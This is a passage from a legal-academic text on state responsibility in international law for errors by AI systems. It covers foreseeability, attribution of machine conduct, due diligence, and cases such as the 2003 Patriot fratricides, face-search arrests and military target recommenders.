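Buchan's examples give a better answer. A state that ignores a storm forecast is responsible if its surveillance drone crashes on a neighbor's territory, but not if freak weather brings down the drone after a forecast of good weather. A state that redeploys a system after opponents have tricked it into misidentifying targets is on notice. If the system passed comprehensive tests and had resisted such tricks before, a new trick is unforeseeable. In these examples, unpredictability counts against the state only to the extent that testing, past experience or checking the forecast would have reduced it.

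Whether a state can ever lawfully use an opaque model depends on what the law requires it to be confident about. No test can predict every output, but a good one can show roughly how often the model errs and about whom. If the law required confidence about every output, states could not use such a model, but they could not employ soldiers either, because no one can predict everything a soldier will do.

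Language models are a current example, since they sometimes invent facts and sources. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* that fabrication is a "foreseeable engineering risk", so lawyers cannot excuse themselves by calling the model a black box. They calculate the output of one highly simplified attention head, the component that weighs earlier words when a model chooses the next one. Given a prompt that mixes plain facts with an unsettled legal question, it produces two items of harmless repetition, six of correct analysis and then a fabrication, which someone who checked only the opening would miss.

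The calculation is weak evidence about real models because its result depends on numbers chosen by hand. Correct analysis is given a similarity score of 0.72 with falsehood but only 0.64 with itself, so a long enough run of correct output must eventually turn false. The paper describes this model as a deliberate simplification, and its legal conclusion barely depends on it. Courts in several countries have already encountered invented citations, and professional bodies have issued guidance on the danger. Anyone who uses a language model now has notice of this kind of failure, even if nobody can predict which citation will be false. The paper is about lawyers' duties, but a ministry that used such a model to summarize asylum files would find it just as hard to claim that it was surprised by false output.

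### The Patriot missile and the Tornado

Foreseeability is easier to judge with a documented failure. Late on March 22, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defense missile hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the findings of the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

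The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) flying straight at the battery. The crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet once its flight path changed.

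The inquiry found many contributing causes:

- The computer's criteria for recognizing these missiles were very broad, because they covered models from all over the world and not just the known threat from Iraq.
- The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit did not display.
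- All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted identification code, but the battery had not loaded it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot in January 2005. It found that the encrypted identification system had performed very poorly in the war. The board was not surprised, because many training exercises had shown the same weakness, but it was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. It also criticized the practice of operating the Patriot largely automatically and training crews to trust the software.

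There is a good case for constructive knowledge of this kind of failure, although nobody could have foreseen the exact combination of faults and no international court ever ruled on the question. The coalition had written procedures for aircraft whose identification equipment had failed, so its planners expected such failures, and exercises had shown that they happened often. This does not prove that anyone knew the Patriot would mistake a descending jet for a missile, because its overly broad missile criteria were a separate fault. But someone who considered both faults together could have worked out that a friendly aircraft was in danger if it did not answer and flew a little like a missile.

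On April 2, another Patriot killed a US Navy pilot, Nathan White, as he returned to the carrier Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). This time the system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. The failure was new if the earlier error is defined narrowly as mistaking jets for anti-radiation missiles, but the United States had known about it for eleven days if the error is defined as mistaking friendly jets for missiles. The broader definition seems right, because it was specific enough to justify holding fire on a lone track until someone had checked it with another unit.

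### Whose knowledge counts?

Other parts of the coalition knew Tornados were flying home that night. The inquiry thought the Patriot crew would probably have recognized the jet as friendly if they had had access to wider information. When one part of a state knows about an error and the part using the software does not, it matters whether the law combines their knowledge.

Because international law treats the state as a single person, a state could be said to know everything its officials collectively know. The Srebrenica judgment gives this view some support. Serbia had a duty to help arrest General Ratko Mladić, whom a UN tribunal had indicted for genocide. According to press reports, Serbia's foreign minister said that the intelligence services knew where Mladić lived but had not told the officials who could order his arrest. The International Court of Justice noted that Serbia did not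 dispute this, and held that Serbia had failed to cooperate with the tribunal despite those officials' reported ignorance. The judgment's support is limited because the services had allegedly kept quiet out of loyalty to Mladić, and the Court announced no general rule about combining officials' knowledge.

*Osman* points towards a narrower approach. The European Court of Human Rights asked what the school had probably told the police, rather than treating the police as knowing everything that the school and the education authority knew.

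A sensible rule, which no court has squarely adopted, would treat a state as knowing about an error if the person who held the information had a duty to pass it on or if the operator had good reason to ask for it. This is a middle position. Attributing every official's knowledge to the whole state would go too far, since the army would then be treated as knowing what a junior statistician in the fisheries ministry wrote in a memo. But if only the operators' own knowledge counted, a state could avoid knowing about errors by keeping its operators uninformed.

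A state should count as knowing about an error found by a tester it hired to look for errors, even if the report never left the procurement office. It should also count as knowing what another of its agencies learned from using the same software for a similar task, if the two agencies had an ordinary way to share that information. A vendor is a private company, and the state does not acquire knowledge the vendor keeps to itself just by being a customer. The state does know what the vendor told the procurement office, and if it never asked for test figures, it may have constructive knowledge of what they would have shown.

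On this approach, a claimant does not need to find one official who knew everything. Stoyanova notes that in a case about a dangerous rubbish tip, the European Court found it enough that Turkish authorities "at several levels" knew or ought to have known of the danger. A criminal trial, by contrast, has to answer Scherer's question of which officer in a long chain of command should have known what the weapon would do.

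### When nobody ran a test

Stoyanova distinguishes three meanings of "ought to have known", which the European Court has not kept separate. The choice among them affects whether a police force ought to have known about errors in face search software that it bought without asking for test results or testing it.

| What the force ought to have known | Result for the untested software |
|---|---|
| What the available science showed | The force has constructive knowledge if published research had found the same problem in similar software |
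| What it would have learned by doing its duty | The force has constructive knowledge if it had a duty to test and a test would have revealed the problem |
| What the information in its hands showed | The force has no constructive knowledge, because it had no information |

Under the last reading, the force benefits from not looking, and Stoyanova warns that a state could use its own failure to excuse the harm that followed. The reading based on available science can be too harsh, because research may be inconclusive or may concern a different product. The reading based on duty is the most convincing, but it requires a duty to find out. English judges found such a duty in equality law in the *Bridges* case on police face recognition. These duties are easier to justify where mistakes are serious and tests are cheap. Stoyanova observes that the European Court expects states to keep monitoring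 inherently dangerous activities, and using a target recommender fits that description fairly well.

The state should also be charged with knowing only what a reasonable test would have found. Suppose that 10 percent of the people a system flags are false positives. The chance that a random sample of 50 flags contains none is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 percent, so an army that skipped this small test could hardly plead ignorance. If the error affects only one flag in 1,000, a sample of 300 would miss it about 74 percent of the time. A state that never tested was still careless, but it is much less clear that it should have known about that error.

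A state that has run no tests may also have trouble defending itself. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice said that a state asked for an explanation cannot simply reply that it did not know, and may have to describe how it used the means it had to find out. If the state's army never tested its software, a truthful answer would provide much of the evidence against the state.

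## Is a machine's error an act of the state?

A state is responsible only for conduct that international law treats as its own, even if it knows that its software mistakes taxi drivers for couriers. The International Law Commission explains that this generally means the conduct of the state's organs of government and of others who act under the direction, instigation or control of those organs. The Commission's 2001 articles sort these people and bodies into several categories, none of which mentions software.

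### What officials do with the software

Article 4 covers state organs at every level of government, including ministries, courts, armies and police forces. The officer who approves the taxi driver's name, the detective who makes an arrest and the caseworker who suspends a payment all act for the state, however junior they are. Article 4 also covers the officials who bought the software. According to the Commission's commentary, reprinted in the United Nations' *Materials on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2012), a state organ that signs a contract performs an act of the state even if the deal is purely commercial.

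Under Article 7, an official's conduct is an act of the state even if the official exceeds their authority or disobeys instructions, as long as they were acting in an official capacity. If a detective in the invented police force ignores its policy and arrests a woman on a face match alone, the arrest is still an act of the state. In the Caire case, an extreme precedent, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks and shot him. The claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used means that came with it.

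Purely private acts fall outside Article 7. A detective who used the face search to find out whom his ex-wife was dating would be close to the line between private and official conduct. The commentary adds that this line may not matter if the misuse is so regular that the state should have noticed and stopped it. A police force that logs every search could hardly claim that it had no way of noticing fifty private ones.

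### The system as a tool

On the main view, an AI system is legally a tool, and the state's act is a person's decision to field it or to follow its output. In *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) apply this view to cyber weapons that act without human approval of each step. They argue that if a military command fields such a weapon, Article 4 settles attribution, whoever or whatever carried out the particular action.

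They warn against relying on Article 8, which covers people outside the state's organs who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice applies a strict test of control. In Nicaragua v. United States, the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels and helped them select targets. It still declined to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts without proof that the United States had effective control of the operations involved. If a court applied this test to a machine, a state could argue that it lacked effective control because the machine was unpredictable. The state would then benefit from having fielded a less controllable weapon.

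Boutin looks for the person whose conduct contributed to the harm, and who that is depends on the system. For software that helps a soldier see, it is the soldier, who can also look at the scene directly. The operator of an air defense system in automatic mode may be able to abort an attack but has very little time or information, so Boutin turns to the people who activated the system and set its limits. The target recommender falls between these two cases. Officers' approval is enough for attribution if they can really evaluate each name, but if approval is a formality, Boutin would rely on the commanders' decision to adopt the system.

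Boutin's reasoning depends on causation, since an operator who cannot influence the outcome has arguably not acted. Rohit Gupta, in Verfassungsblog's *Who Let the Bots Out* (2024), calls this a fundamental error because causation is not the basis of attribution. The objection seems right for an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name, as one officer reported doing with Lavender. Approving a strike is an act of a state organ even if the officer had no real means of judging the recommendation. But Boutin's search for the person with influence is still useful for deciding whether a duty was breached, because a commander who adopted the system without checking its reliability is more likely to have breached one than the officer at the screen.

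Often nobody chose the particular outcome. For example, no one in the army decided that a midwife should die because she drives at night. On the tool view, the attack is still attributable to the state because someone decided to field the system. A state that lays a minefield is likewise answerable for laying it, although nobody chose who would step on a mine. The remaining dispute is whether the decision to field the system, or the resulting attack, broke a rule.

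### Should a fully autonomous weapon count as an organ?

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts the tool view as present law but suggests a different rule for weapons that could change their own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework. Pacholska wrote that no such weapon existed. If a state fielded one, the law could treat it as an agent of the state, on the same footing as an organ under Article 4. Its conduct would then be attributed to the state directly rather than through the commander. The weapon would not become a legal person or bear any blame.

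The proposal has a weak legal basis. In an early opinion, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the United Nations as "any person through whom it acts". Pacholska sees nothing in this definition that excludes objects, but the word "person" is a fairly serious obstacle. A court that read it to include objects would be making new law. Pacholska acknowledges that the proposal is about what the law could become.

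Supporters of a new rule want to be fair to commanders. A commander might use a weapon that has passed its legal review, in conditions like those of its tests, only for it to malfunction and kill villagers. Pacholska argues that if the state's responsibility depends on the commander's wrongful conduct, the commander would have to face disciplinary or even criminal charges. That would be unfair, but attribution does not require it. A court can attribute the commander's decision to the state without finding the commander personally at fault, and the state can pay reparation without putting anyone on trial.

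The organ view would matter more for what a court examines. On the tool view, if the only relevant duty is to take care and the commander did so, the state has not breached that duty. If the weapon counted as an organ, the court could also examine the weapon's own conduct in shooting the villagers. The court would then have to decide whether the weapon took enough care, and it is unclear whether to compare it with a reasonable soldier or with other weapons of its kind. Pacholska leaves for further research how the rules on organs would apply to objects.

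Under an obligation of result, the organ view would make a breach easier to explain, because the shooting itself would be the state's act. But a court could probably reach the same conclusion on the tool view. If a state launches an unmanned aircraft that strays over a border, it is natural to say that the state has entered its neighbor's airspace, even though nobody steered the aircraft there. Force majeure supports this reading, since a state needs an excuse only for its own acts. The organ view therefore solves a fairly small problem, and it requires inventing a standard of care for machines.

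Boutin considers a similar solution for future systems that might act as independent agents. A court could treat such a system as acting on the state's instructions or under its control, which would bring it under Article 8. Boutin is wary of this because it implies that AI systems can have a degree of subjectivity, and would rather preserve the role of humans. Boutin still offers this solution and concludes that there is no gap in state responsibility, which contradicts Gupta's reading that Boutin absolves the state in this scenario.

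Gupta proposes a duty to prevent harm by rogue systems, modeled on the duty to protect people from private violence. As Gupta concedes in the Verfassungsblog article, this is a due diligence duty, so a state could plead that it had made its best efforts. It also seems a step backwards for a state's own weapons, because it would treat the harm they cause like violence by private individuals whom the state had failed to restrain.

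### A contractor, an ally and an enemy

Attribution gets harder when someone outside the state runs the system. Under Article 5, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is doing so at the time. Maddocks, writing in the Virginia Journal of International Law, explains that the rule is meant to stop states from avoiding responsibility by outsourcing their traditional functions. The commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. If the welfare agency's contractor has legal power to suspend benefits, its decision to suspend a fruit picker's payments is an act of the state. If the contractor only calculates scores, its calculations may not be acts of the state, but the caseworker's decision to act on a score still is.

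A company that runs the target recommender under an ordinary service contract is harder to classify, because the commentary requires a law that specifically authorizes the exercise of public authority. *Bloody Battlefields, Clean Hands?*, an article on private military companies, argues that Article 5 covers any such company employed for functions that are inherent and exclusive to governments. Choosing whom to attack in a war would be an obvious candidate. A 2006 arbitral decision, reproduced in the United Nations collection, gives some support for a flexible reading. The tribunal attributed to Egypt a state-owned company's role in privatizing hotels, even if no law had officially empowered the company.

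On the narrower reading, the taxi driver's family could still rely on Article 8 if the contractor's staff were following an officer's instructions. That argument could fail, though, because according to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out the instructions unlawfully. The family may not need either article if a soldier approved or carried out the strike.

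If an ally runs the software and sends the army a list of names, sending the list is the ally's act, and attacking someone on it is the army's. Under Article 6, the ally's analysts would count as the army's own only if the ally had placed them at the army's disposal, under its exclusive direction and control. Ordinary cooperation is not enough. The army could argue that it had good reason to trust the list, but that would affect whether it took enough care, not whose act the strike was.

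An enemy might also tamper with the system. If hackers alter the target recommender so that it marks ambulance drivers, and an officer approves one of the names, the strike is still the army's act, whether or not the tampering excuses it. If the hackers take over an armed drone and fly it into a market, it is hard to find any decision by the army to attack. The state that owns the drone would be responsible, at most, for failing to secure it. Similarly, under the commentary, a host state is not responsible for the seizure itself when private individuals take over an embassy, but it is responsible if it fails to take all necessary steps to protect the embassy or regain control of it.

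Blaming a government for hacking requires more than tracing the hackers' computers. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), a report by European and Chinese experts, distinguishes technical, political and legal attribution, and concludes that only legal attribution can establish a wrongful act. Malik and colleagues point out that, according to the Tallinn Manual, a leading expert study of the law on cyber operations, the fact that an operation came from government computers is usually not enough evidence to attribute it to that state.

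Under Article 11, conduct that was not originally a state's own also becomes its act if the state acknowledges and adopts it. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that the continuing occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other state organs approved it and decided to prolong it. Verbal approval alone is generally not enough. If volunteers attacked enemy trucks with their own AI-guided drones, a minister's congratulations would not make the attacks acts of the state, but a clear announcement that the government was adopting the campaign as its own would.

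### Exporting a system with a known flaw

Suppose the country where the target recommender was developed sells it to a foreign army, knowing that it confuses taxi drivers with couriers. The strikes are the buyer's acts, but Article 16 makes a state responsible for aiding another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and would also be acting wrongfully if it committed the act itself.

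According to the Nuhanovic Foundation, which works on reparations for war victims, the commentary adds that the wrongful act must actually take place and that the assisting state must intend it to. The aid need not be essential, but it must contribute significantly to the act. An exporter that met these conditions would be responsible for its own assistance, but not for the strike itself.

States have argued over this kind of assistance for years. Moynihan (2016), in a paper for the think tank Chatham House, mentions states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states that allegedly helped with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan. How much knowledge or intent Article 16 requires is still disputed, and the Nuhanovic Foundation attributes some of the uncertainty to a lack of case law.

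An exporter that knows only the error rate is probably not responsible under Article 16. A careful buyer might check where each person works before attacking, so the exporter does not yet know that the buyer will use the software unlawfully. The case against the exporter is much stronger if it keeps supplying updates after learning that the buyer approves names without checking them and has already killed a dozen taxi drivers. Boutin likewise suggests that recurrent targeting mistakes could make a state aware that an ally is misusing the targets the state supplies.

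Even then, the exporter might say that it wanted the license fee and regretted the deaths. This would be a defense if Article 16 requires that the exporter's purpose was to help the buyer break the law, but not if near certainty about the consequences is enough. The second reading is more convincing when supplies are ongoing, because the exporter can stop them once it knows their effects.

Boutin reads Article 16 as requiring actual knowledge, so it is not enough that the exporter ought to have known. The Srebrenica judgment similarly required more knowledge for complicity in genocide than for failing to prevent it. A strict knowledge requirement gives exporters a reason not to ask buyers about their results.

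Other duties may reduce that incentive. Under Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, states must ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and Boutin considers constructive knowledge sufficient for this duty. Before exporting items, parties to the Arms Trade Treaty must assess the risk that the buyer will use them for serious violations. Boutin argues that the treaty covers military AI that can be used in weapons systems, though it is less clear whether it covers a separate program that only recommends targets.

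### Why breach is usually harder to prove

When state software is faulty, a complainant can usually attribute the error to the state by pointing to an official who bought the software, switched it on or followed its advice. Some lawyers doubt that attribution will remain this easy. Pacholska cites Castel and Castel, who argue that a state cannot be responsible for a fully autonomous machine unless it has direct and effective control over the machine's conduct. Jaemin Lee, whose work Gupta criticizes, thinks attribution depends on how the nature of AI is eventually settled in law. These doubts concern machines far more independent than a system that sends every target recommendation to an officer.

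A hypothetical case from Pacholska shows how attribution can be straightforward when breach is not. An automated defense system guards a military base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack walk towards the base in the dark, carrying machetes for protection. The system identifies them as a possible threat, and they do not respond to its warning lights and sounds. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander orders the attack. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation.

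The state is answerable for the commander's conduct in both versions, because the commander is a state organ who either ordered the attack or fielded the system that carried it out. But Pacholska finds a breach only when the system fires by itself, because in that case the state has not done everything feasible to verify the target. When the sentries check, Pacholska assumes that no further precaution was feasible and argues that an honest and reasonable mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. Other scholars disagree and read the ban as applying regardless of what the attacker believed. On Pacholska's account, it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from the sentries or the most advanced AI, as long as the commander complied with the duty to verify the target.

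## How much care does due diligence demand?

In Pacholska's example, the state avoids responsibility only if its commander did everything feasible to find out who the villagers were, so the outcome depends on how much checking the law requires. In war, a specific rule requires attackers to take feasible precautions. Many other obligations of conduct require due diligence, and how much care that demands depends on the size of the risk, what the state knew and what it could do. Courts have developed this standard over some 150 years, mostly in disputes that did not involve software.

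### From a warship to the climate

*La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings, 2024), a proposal for the International Law Commission's new topic, traces due diligence to nineteenth-century practice on neutrality and on the protection of foreigners. In the best-known early case, a British yard built the warship Alabama for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American officials warned the British government, but it did not stop the ship from sailing in July 1862. The Alabama went on to capture or destroy dozens of merchant ships. In 1872, arbitrators in Geneva held that Britain had failed to use due diligence. They said that a neutral state must take care in proportion to the risks its failure would create for the warring sides. They also rejected Britain's argument that its own laws had given it too little power to act. By the same reasoning, a welfare agency could not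 excuse its failure to test an AI system by saying that no regulation allowed it to order a test.

In its 2007 Srebrenica judgment, the International Court of Justice made capacity a factor in how much care a state owes. How much Serbia had to do to prevent genocide depended on its ability to influence the people likely to commit it, which in turn depended on factors such as distance and political ties. The court also held that a state cannot defend itself by showing that its efforts would have failed anyway. A state can rarely claim that it has little influence over its own software. A small country that rents a foreign model may be unable to retrain the model, but can stop using it.

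Three years later, in the Pulp Mills case, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two mills on the river between them. The Court said that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly. If a project may cause significant harm across a border, the state must assess the likely effects before the project starts and monitor them while it runs. Uruguay had breached its duties to inform and negotiate, but Argentina did not prove that the one mill that was built had unlawfully polluted the river. The Court let each state decide most of what an assessment must contain. This would be a weakness in a rule for AI, because a state could easily design a test that its software will pass.

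The climate opinion of July 2025 put more weight on science. As Ridings summarizes it, a state's measures must take account of scientific and technological information, international rules and standards, and the state's own capabilities, and compliance is judged objectively. The care required can change over time. If the same approach applied to AI, a police force could not keep using an old test after researchers found a much better way to detect the same errors.

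The Court also called the standard "stringent", as the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had done before it. Ridings thinks that due diligence can therefore no longer mean different things to different people, but also points out that neither court explained what a stringent standard requires that a lower one does not. A state can tell from the word that it must be careful, but not how many tests it must run.

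### The International Law Commission's current work

Ridings's first report to the Commission (A/CN.4/792, March 4, 2026) is mostly a survey. According to the UN's outline, Ridings reviews the material from the late nineteenth century onward, identifies questions for later reports and discusses what form the final product might take. Members debated the report from June 30 to July 6 (International Law Commission, *Daily Bulletin*, 2026). In May, during the first part of the same session, the Commission had sent its drafting committee draft rules on several other topics but none on due diligence, so for now the project gives a court questions to consider but no new test to apply.

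The largest open question is whether due diligence is a duty in its own right or only a standard for measuring compliance with other duties. Ridings finds support for both views. Under the Corfu Channel formula, a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of others. Many states treat this as a separate duty when they explain how international law applies in cyberspace. Elsewhere, due diligence is usually tied to another rule, such as the duty to prevent environmental harm. In a lecture on the climate opinion, Ridings says a pivotal question is whether the Court made room for a general duty not to harm other states' rights and interests.

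If there is a general duty of due diligence, a state whose citizens are harmed by a neighbor's faulty AI software could rely on it directly. If not, the state must first identify a specific rule that the carelessness breached. But a general duty would protect states from one another, so it would do little for a seasonal worker whose own government suspended her benefits.

Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the Commission, agreed with Ridings that it would be premature to take a categorical position. But in his *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (Oyarzábal, 2026), he also noted that most states in the climate proceedings had linked due diligence to primary obligations in some way. He warned against treating environmental law as a template for other fields, because some of its elements may be too specific to transfer without distortion. This warning matters for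 AI because the duties to assess and monitor come largely from cases about pollution. An assessment of a mill's effect on a river may stay useful for years longer than an assessment of a target recommender, whose behavior can change with a software update.

The International Law Association set up a study group to see how far different areas of law share an understanding of due diligence (French and Stephens, 2014, *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*). Oyarzábal says the association discontinued the group because it lacked a workable method for comparing those areas.

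Ridings also asks whether due diligence brings fault back into state responsibility, after the Commission left it out of the 2001 articles as a general requirement. A related puzzle is that due diligence seems to aim at results, but states are judged only on their conduct. Oyarzábal has a helpful answer. He argues that where a rule states what care is required, taking that care is itself the result the rule demands. If a rule requires a state to test a weapon before adopting it, a court can ask whether the officials ran the test and need not ask whether they were blameworthy.

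Governments' reactions have so far been fairly general. In the 2025 debate of the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee, the United Kingdom welcomed the new topic but urged the International Law Commission to close other topics early to keep its workload manageable. The European Union stressed the importance of a stringent standard of due diligence, though in connection with sea-level rise. The committee began debating the Commission's latest report on October 26, 2026. On her web page *International Law Commission*, Ridings adds that states have been asked for examples of their practice to help with her second report.

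### Does the standard cover a state's own machines?

Due diligence developed as a duty to restrain others. Britain should have stopped a shipbuilder, and Serbia should have used its influence over an army that was not its own. One could conclude that due diligence does not apply to a target recommender that belongs to a state's own army, and that only stricter duties do.

Two environmental texts show that due diligence can cover a state's own conduct as well as that of private parties. In Pulp Mills, the Court expected vigilance over both public and private operators, so the standard would also have applied to a state-owned mill. A resolution of the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, similarly requires states to exercise due diligence for "all activities under their jurisdiction or control" that may harm the environment beyond national borders.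 Under the resolution, the standard varies with the probability and degree of the risk.

A better version of the argument for stricter duties starts from the distinction between states' negative duties not to do certain harms themselves and their positive duties to protect people from harm by others. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) draws this distinction for AI and, in human rights law, ties due diligence to the positive duties. Suppose a city's police jail a woman only because face search software picked her out. Whether they broke the ban on arbitrary detention depends on whether they had proper grounds to hold her, and it would be odd to defend them by saying that the force had tried very hard to prevent arbitrary detentions in general.

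The two positions are compatible, because several rules can apply to a single use of software. A duty to prevent harm requires due diligence, whether the danger comes from a private company or a ministry. A prohibition on causing the harm applies separately, and the state cannot weaken it by showing that it procured the software carefully. Some rules on a state's own conduct themselves require care, such as the duty to verify targets before an attack. Due diligence is therefore a minimum standard for the state's own machines, and any stricter rules still apply. How far particular prohibitions allow for an honest mistake is a separate dispute.

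Applying both due diligence and prohibitions also has a practical advantage. An army held only to due diligence could treat the people it killed by mistake as victims of an accident it had tried to prevent, while prohibitions alone might not cover a reckless purchase until somebody got hurt.

### Coco and Dias's account for AI

Coco and Dias think international law contains a "patchwork" of protective duties, each with its own trigger, rather than one general duty of care for AI. Four of these duties matter most here.

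| Duty | What triggers it, according to Coco and Dias | What a breach requires |
|---|---|---|
| Not to allow one's territory to be used against other states' rights (the Corfu Channel principle) | The state knew or should have known of the acts | An act contrary to another state's rights occurs |
| To prevent significant harm across borders (the no-harm principle) | A risk of such harm exists | The harm occurs and the state of origin fails to compensate |
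| To ensure respect for the law of armed conflict | A violation is objectively foreseeable | The violation occurs |
| To protect human rights | A violation is objectively foreseeable | The state fails to do what it reasonably could |

Coco and Dias illustrate the first duty with a hypothetical state that lets companies on its territory use face recognition on ethnic groups abroad that the software was not trained to recognize. They argue that the state should have known about the danger because AI is well known to fail in situations it was not trained for. This test is useful because officials can apply it without understanding how the model works. They need to know only what data the developer used to train it and where the system will operate.

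They also argue that more dangerous uses demand more care. The no-harm principle covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster. For lethal autonomous weapons, or AI that controls power systems in nuclear plants, they think even the slightest chance of a malfunction requires the utmost care. States need not do the impossible, but even a poor state must set up the minimum administration needed to carry out its duties.

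Coco and Dias say that what states already know about AI's unpredictability puts them on notice of likely harm. This argument, like Buchan's similar one, is open to the objection that it makes almost every failure foreseeable. The example of a system used on ethnic groups it wasn't trained on is much stronger because the state has an obvious remedy, which is to restrict that use until someone has tested it.

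The no-harm principle is also a shaky basis for claims about software. The International Law Commission's articles on preventing cross-border harm deal only with physical effects. Coco and Dias cite practice on lost revenue, anxiety about nuclear damage and the cost of relocating people to argue that the principle goes further. They may be right, but these examples are quite different from a disinformation campaign, which they also think the principle covers.

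Their view of when a state breaches the principle is hard to reconcile with the climate opinion, which came out after they wrote the chapter in 2021. They say a state commits no breach until the harm has occurred and the state has failed to compensate the victim. The Court said that a state commits a wrong if it fails to exercise due diligence in preventing significant environmental harm. The Court's version is preferable, because under theirs a rich state could be careless as long as it compensated the victims.

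Coco and Dias also suggest that closing gaps in accountability might require holding states responsible for violations caused by negligence, or even strictly liable for machine errors. Strict liability fits poorly with due diligence, since a strictly liable state must answer for the harm however careful it was. The legal support is also thin, as they cite the comments under a blog post for strict liability. This part is better read as a proposal for reform.

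### What a state should do about a known flaw

A state that discovers its AI tends to make a certain kind of error can take six steps, drawn from the cases and from Coco and Dias's suggestions. Some of the steps have stronger legal support than others, and much of that support comes from pollution or weapons law.

| Step | What existing law supports | What Coco and Dias propose or report |
|---|---|---|
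| Investigate | Assessment of projects that risk significant cross-border environmental harm; legal review of new weapons | Impact assessment of AI systems generally, by impartial and diverse experts |
| Test in realistic conditions | Weapons reviews must consider normal or expected use | Tests of how the system behaves in situations nobody predicted |
| Limit use | Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods | Minimum accuracy before anyone acts; limits on place, duration and type of target |
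| Monitor | Monitoring of the environmental effects of a project while it runs | Periodic legal review of weapons that keep learning |
| Correct | Measures must keep up with scientific knowledge, as in the climate opinion | Technical changes that remove bias or give priority to more reliable data |
| Suspend | Attackers must call off an attack once the target turns out not to be military | Automatic shutdown after a set time or when a critical safety feature degrades |

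For a welfare agency, the authority in the middle column is mainly an analogy. No general treaty requires the agency to assess its fraud detector the way a pulp mill must be assessed. The analogy is still reasonable, because an agency that can check for serious harm with modest resources will find it hard to explain why it did not. The analogy is weakest for suspension, because the rule in armed conflict requires an officer to call off a single attack on a mistaken target and does not mention withdrawing the software that produced the mistake.

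Due diligence still supports an argument for suspension. Suppose the army knows that a tenth of the people its target recommender marks are civilians. It excludes taxi drivers from the list until an officer has checked where they work, runs the system for a month and counts again. If the figure falls sharply, the limit has achieved most of the legal purpose of a suspension. If it stays near one in ten and nobody can think of another remedy, the army can prevent these mistakes only if it stops relying on the list. It chose targets before it had the software, so it could hardly call this impossible.

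States will be tempted to skip counting errors again after they try to fix them. The welfare agency could test its training slide about seasonal workers by comparing how many fruit pickers were wrongly suspended before and after caseworkers saw it. Without that comparison, the slide is evidence that the agency knew about the problem, but very little evidence that it did anything effective.

Adding a human reviewer has the same weakness. Coco and Dias stress the reviewer's effectiveness at reducing the risk, which takes training, expert knowledge and enough independence to disagree with the machine. An army could measure this in an exercise by mixing known civilians into a list of recommended targets and counting how many the officers reject. If the officers approve nearly all of the civilians, the state should not count their review as a safeguard.

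Coco and Dias are stricter about systems that nobody can explain. They accept indirect methods, such as a counterfactual explanation, which shows what would have to change for the system to give a different answer. For example, the target recommender might no longer mark a man if he had phoned half as many people. If even indirect methods fail, they think states should avoid machine learning and perhaps return to older software whose rules a programmer can read. This seems too strict as a general rule, and no court has imposed it. An opaque model that makes few mistakes in good tests may be safer than a readable one that makes many. Their rule is more convincing where an error would kill someone and the state has no other way to check the answer.

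### Reasonable care or an abundance of caution?

The six steps do not specify how far a state must go with each. Ashley Deeks, an American scholar of international law who writes about AI and the use of force, describes a choice between "objective reasonableness" and a stricter "abundance of caution". Under objective reasonableness, a court compares the state with a reasonable state in the same position, so it does not matter whether officials sincerely thought they had done enough. An abundance of caution would require further checks even when a reasonable state might already be ready to act.

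International law has no settled list of those further checks. Earlier work by Deeks, Noam Lubell and Daragh Murray, on which Coco and Dias draw, contains some plausible candidates. A state could set a minimum accuracy below which nobody may act on the output, restrict the system to informing decisions rather than making them, or train operators to resist automation bias. Independent confirmation from a source the software did not use would be a natural addition, as would a second reviewer who does not know what the first decided.

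The face search shows how the two standards differ. The police received the manufacturer's figures, so they know that the software errs far more often with dark-skinned women. Suppose they run 200 searches a year on stills of such women, and 60 of those searches return the wrong person as the top match.

A reasonable force would not arrest anyone from this group on a match alone. Some of the invented force's detectives do so despite its policy, so having the policy is not enough. The force should require evidence that does not depend on the woman's face, such as a phone record that places her near the crime. Showing her photograph to an eyewitness would be a poor substitute. The software matched her because she looks like the person in the still, so the witness may make the same mistake. If this requirement exposed 54 of the 60 wrong matches, up to six women a year would still face wrongful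 arrest.

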